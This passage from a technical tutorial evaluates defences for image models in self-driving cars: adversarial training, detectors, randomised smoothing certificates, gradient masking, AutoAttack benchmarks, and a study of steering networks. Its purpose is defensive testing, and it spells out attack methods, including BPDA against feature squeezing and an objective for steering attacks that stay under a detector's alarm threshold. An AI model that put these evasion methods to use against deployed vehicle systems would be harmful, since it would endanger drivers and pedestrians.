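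For a linear model, the formula in the first section gives the worst change to an image exactly, so PGD isn't needed to find it. Training on images changed in this way pushes the model towards smaller weights relative to its scores.

The altered images have to be recomputed after each update because the update changes the weights, and with them the worst δ. A tester who computes one set of adversarial examples and adds it to the training data isn't solving this min-max problem. The model may learn to handle those images while an attacker finds new ones. Nicolae and colleagues describe a trainer in ART that can also take its examples from a different model, and training on those examples has the same weakness.

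The protection from adversarial training depends on the set of input changes used in training. For a model to be protected from patches, the inner maximisation has to include patches with realistic sizes and viewing angles.

### Detectors and postprocessors

Nicolae and colleagues describe three detectors in ART. The first trains a separate classifier on clean and adversarial images. The second does the same with the activations of one layer in the original model, and the third looks for unusual patterns. The first two may miss attacks that were not in their training set, which was also a concern with the AD² detector.

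Postprocessors limit what an attacker learns from each query, but often not by much. The attacker in the first section raised one input by 0.01 to measure the slope. Rounding scores to one decimal place would hide that slope, because 0.50 and 0.51 both become 0.5. But the attacker could raise the input by 0.1 instead, see a score of 0.6 and recover the correct slope. HEART's *How to Create Defenses* uses another postprocessor, HighConfidence, which returns only probabilities above a threshold.

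Postprocessing makes sense for an online service, but it does nothing against a white-box attacker, who can skip it, or against decision-based attacks, which use only the final answer. In a car, outsiders normally can't see the model's output probabilities anyway.

### Certification

A certificate is a mathematical proof that input changes up to a given size ε cannot change a model's answer, whereas the defences above can only be tested. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes two methods that calculate the range of outputs such changes can produce. For the three-input model with ε = 0.05, the score can move by at most 0.3 from 0.5, so it stays between 0.2 and 0.8 and the answer cannot change. At ε = 0.1 the range is −0.1 to 1.1, and there is no certificate. In deep networks the calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer and are often too wide to prove anything.

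Randomised smoothing, which ART also includes, works with large networks. The program adds random noise to the image many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the model returns class A for at least a share p of all noisy copies, where p is above one half. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

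can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. On the 384×160 image from earlier sections, this radius covers a change of about a third of a grey level in every value. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 has a length of 1, which is already outside the radius. Turning the 40×40 patch from black to white has a length of 69.3.

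The model also has to cope with noise of 64 grey levels (0.25 × 255), which lowers its accuracy. Because the program can't test all possible noise, it estimates p, the probability that a noisy copy gives class A, from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give class A, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. At 5 milliseconds per pass, the 1,000 copies take five seconds unless the computer processes many at once, but a car that receives ten frames per second has only a tenth of a second for each frame.

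The certificate still has some value because, within its radius, it holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it applies only to the smoothed model, so a tester can't compute the certificate and then use the original model in the car.

### How a defence can look stronger than it is

An attack computed without the defence usually makes the defence look too strong. An attack computed through the defence can do the same if the defence removes the gradient the attack needs without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

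Feature squeezing can illustrate both problems in the three-input model, whose weights are (1, −2, 3). The input (0.52, 0.61, 0.40) scores 0.5, so the answer is A. The squeezer uses three bits, or eight levels. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.12, takes steps of 0.03, and stops when the model under attack gives the wrong answer.

| How the attack treats the squeezer | Final input | Score without squeezing | Score with squeezing | Final answer |
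|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores it | (0.43, 0.70, 0.31) | −0.04 | 0.14 | A |
| uses its exact gradient | (0.52, 0.61, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.14 | A |
| approximates its gradient | (0.40, 0.73, 0.28) | −0.22 | −0.71 | **B** |

In the first row, the attack stops after three steps, when it fools the undefended model. The squeezer then rounds all three numbers back to their original values, so the defence seems to work.

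In the second row, the attack includes the squeezer but never moves from its starting point, because rounding produces a step function whose gradient is zero on each step.

The third attack runs the real squeezer to get the answer, but computes the gradient as if the squeezer returned its input unchanged, which gives the slopes of the linear model. Because the attack checks the defended answer, it takes a fourth step that the first attack didn't take, and this step breaks the defence.

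According to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, ART's preprocessors use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) by default, provided that the tester puts the defence inside the wrapper. The default approximation is reasonable when the defence's output looks much like its input, as with mild compression. It would be wrong for a defence that rotates the image, and the tester would have to write a better one in the preprocessor's `estimate_gradient` function.

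Attacks on random defences need a different repair. If the defence keeps a different random selection of pixels each time, a single gradient is mostly noise, so the attack should average the gradients from many draws at each step. An attack may need both repairs for the same defence.

BPDA and averaging are adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. No library can supply one for every defence, because the attacker has to work out what each defence relies on. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which introduced BPDA, broke the seven defences by adapting the attack to each.

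### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two specialists may design attacks of different strength. AutoAttack is a standard substitute. It runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The attacks are APGD with cross-entropy loss, APGD with DLR loss, the minimum-norm attack FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The tester doesn't have to choose a step size, which removes a common cause of weak results.

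*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep the comparison fair, it accepts only defences that generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time and don't run an optimisation for each input. Feature squeezing breaks the first rule, and total variance minimisation breaks the second and third. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they have a provable guarantee. The benchmark also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its accuracy figure may be too high.

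Their tutorial runs increasingly strong attacks on one CIFAR-10 model. On 50 images, Foolbox's PGD leaves 58% correctly classified, APGD with the cross-entropy loss leaves 54%, and adding APGD with the DLR loss leaves 52%. The drop from 58% to 52% is only three images, but published results on full test sets have also overstated robustness. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* by Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% robust accuracy for its defence, which AutoAttack lowered to 53.42%.

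Most of the robustness gained from adversarial training is real. Four other defences in RobustBench's 2020 ranking classified 89–94% of clean images correctly but kept less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two of the four had appeared at leading conferences.

The table shows how the scores have developed, according to Croce and colleagues and the 2020 ranking.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
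|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | best in May 2026 | 93.68% | **73.71%** |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | best in May 2026 | 78.62% | **59.68%** |

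The newest models in the May 2026 tables date from 2024, so better ones may exist outside them. The two scores are hard to compare because the ImageNet budget is only half the CIFAR-10 budget. Like any measured robust accuracy, they are only upper limits. In the ResNet-50 rows, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the same architecture by 12.5 percentage points.

For a car, the more serious limitation is that a score at ℓ∞ 8/255 measures only how well a model classifies small photographs into ten classes. The limit on pixel changes also rules out patches with strong colours. The score doesn't cover bounding boxes, video or steering, or account for a braking rule that might correct a wrong answer.

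Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks can come with worse performance in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three models with ℓ∞ robustness classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, so fog is not a typical case, but it is an important one for a car. A manufacturer that picked the 22.0% model would make the car worse in fog, which is common, to protect it from the very rare attacker who can alter every pixel.

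### Four defences on three driving models

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of defences for driving. Its models and attacks are now old, but few other studies show as clearly how a defence can work against one attack and fail against another.

The three networks (Epoch, DAVE-2 and a modified VGG16) each turned recorded camera images into a steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1. An attack counted as successful if it moved the predicted angle by more than 0.3. The threat was malware that alters camera images inside the car.

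The researchers wrote all five attacks themselves because CleverHans and Foolbox focused on classifiers. IT-FGSM takes a few gradient-sign steps. Opt uses a standard optimiser to search for a small change, and AdvGAN trains a network to produce the changes. Opt and AdvGAN also have universal versions, which compute one pattern for all images. The table shows the results for DAVE-2. The third column gives the best result from five models, each retrained with examples from one of the attacks.

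| Attack | Success without a defence | Lowest success after adversarial training | Extra time per frame | Extra GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 31.8% | 11.2% | 62 ms | 17% |
| Opt | 99.3% | 90.3% | 105 ms | 19% |
| Opt, universal | 99.9% | 100% | under 1 ms | 1% |
| AdvGAN | 99.5% | 99.7% | 6 ms | 1% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 96.4% | 89.5% | under 1 ms | 1% |

Adversarial training helped noticeably only against IT-FGSM, the weakest attack. It also raised DAVE-2's steering error on clean images by 6–10%, though the error of the other two networks sometimes fell. This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. Deng and colleagues retrained each model on a dataset with adversarial examples added. The min-max objective requires computing new examples after each update, which they don't describe doing. The attacks also had very different perturbation budgets. AdvGAN could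 change a pixel value by up to 0.3, whereas IT-FGSM's five steps of 0.01 could change it by at most 0.05.

Defensive distillation trains a new network to imitate the original one. On Epoch, it cut IT-FGSM's success rate from about 60% to nearly 10% and also weakened Opt, but it did little against the other three attacks. Deng and colleagues attribute the protection to smoother gradients. This could be gradient masking, since both weakened attacks compute new gradients for each image. A tester could check by computing IT-FGSM images on the original network and showing them to the distilled one. If these images fool the distilled network more often than images computed on it directly, its gradients are misleading.

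The third defence monitors the car's computer for unusual activity. IT-FGSM and Opt need extra computing for every frame, so they are easy to detect. The universal attacks only add a stored pattern, which causes almost no load. A printed patch causes none, because the attacker has done the computing elsewhere beforehand.

#### Feature squeezing as an alarm

The fourth defence was the most successful. It squeezes a copy of the image, compares the steering angles for the two versions, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, it detected 78% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 5% of clean images. At 0.01, it detected almost every attack, but its false alarm rate rose to 40%.

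At ten frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds, and a 40% rate means four per second. The car could wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once every 13 minutes at the 5% rate, but neighbouring frames look alike, so such runs would probably be more frequent.

These figures also come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Deng and colleagues knew of a published way around feature squeezing but left it out because it takes 20–30 seconds for one MNIST digit, which is too slow for real time. That reason doesn't apply to the two attacks in their experiment that use a universal pattern, because the attacker can compute the pattern over several days before the drive.

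An adaptive attack would look for a change δ that maximises

J(δ) = |f(x + δ) − f(x)| − c · max(0, |f(x + δ) − f(s(x + δ))| − T)

f is the steering network, s the squeezer, T the alarm threshold and c a weight. The first term rewards a large steering error. The second penalises the attack only when the squeezed and unsqueezed images give angles more than T apart. If the correct angle is 0 and the altered image gives 0.40 before squeezing and 0.38 after, the car turns the wrong way, but the difference of 0.02 is too small to trigger an alarm with a threshold of 0.05. The attack needs BPDA for the squeezer, and to find a universal pattern, it averages J over many frames. Until someone runs this attack, the 78% is the detection rate only for attackers who don't know about the alarm.

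Deng and colleagues recommend combining several defences. This can help if the defences fail in different situations, but an attacker can add a penalty for each one to the same objective. *Adversarial Example Defense: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*, which they cite for the way around feature squeezing, reports that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one.

They also advise keeping the model secret, because attacks computed on one network succeeded against another only 4% of the time on average. But the highest rate was 30%, and none of the attacks was computed on several networks at once, which usually helps attacks transfer to other networks. Secrecy makes an attack harder, but a manufacturer shouldn't rely on it, because an attacker can buy the car and take it apart.

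### Matching defences to the four attackers

The second section described four people who want a car to drive past a stop sign without stopping. Ordinary engineering addresses the threat from most of them more directly than any defence in the libraries does.

| Attacker | Library defence that may help | Library defence that doesn't fit | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters frames between camera and computer | adversarial training, if the changes stay small | postprocessing | authenticated camera link |
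| Places a printed object by the road | adversarial training with patches | feature squeezing, small-radius certificates | sign map, other sensors |
| Shines light into the camera | training on images with glare | JPEG compression, small-radius certificates | glare check, second camera, safe slowing |
| Tampers with training data or weights | poisoning detection | adversarial training against evasion | signed updates, controlled data sources |

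With an authenticated link, the camera computes a short code from each image, a frame counter and a secret key, and the computer checks the code. Changing one pixel by one grey level makes the check fail, so the defence needs no perturbation limit ε. An old recording also fails because its counter is out of date. The link doesn't stop malware, such as the kind Deng and colleagues assumed, from altering the image after the check. Preventing that requires protecting the computer itself, for instance by letting it start only software signed by the manufacturer.

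Authentication doesn't stop a printed patch, because the camera signs the image with the patch in it. Adversarial training could help, but the tester should measure the share of approaches in which the car misses the sign, using new patches computed against the retrained model. A map of known stop signs also helps, even when a bag covers the sign and image defences can't. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 70% of approaches and the map lacks 5% of signs. If the two failures are independent, the car misses the sign in 3.5% of approaches. The map needs updates, and it can't help with a temporary sign.

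A map can't help detect a pedestrian in a printed T-shirt, but radar or lidar can still detect that something is in the way. The planner must then brake for an obstacle that the camera can't classify, which will cause some unnecessary stops.

Blinding light is easy to detect because it turns a large part of the image white. A simple check can count the white pixels and make the car slow down, although a low sun will sometimes trigger it too. A second camera in a different position may still have a clear view. If the attacker instead projects a false image, the two cameras' views will probably conflict unless the attacker manages to aim at both.

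Signed updates stop an outsider from replacing the weights on their way to the car, but they don't reveal a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned images before the manufacturer signed it. A library is most useful for finding such backdoors. Nicolae and colleagues describe activation clustering, which records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image and splits each class into two groups. In a poisoned class, one group may contain the attacker's images. In their example with handwritten digits, one of the two groups labelled "five" consisted of fours with a small dot in the corner.

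The method always produces two groups, even in clean data, so a person or a further test has to determine whether one of them is suspicious. For stop signs, an engineer could look through the smaller group for a repeated sticker, remove the images that show it and retrain the model.
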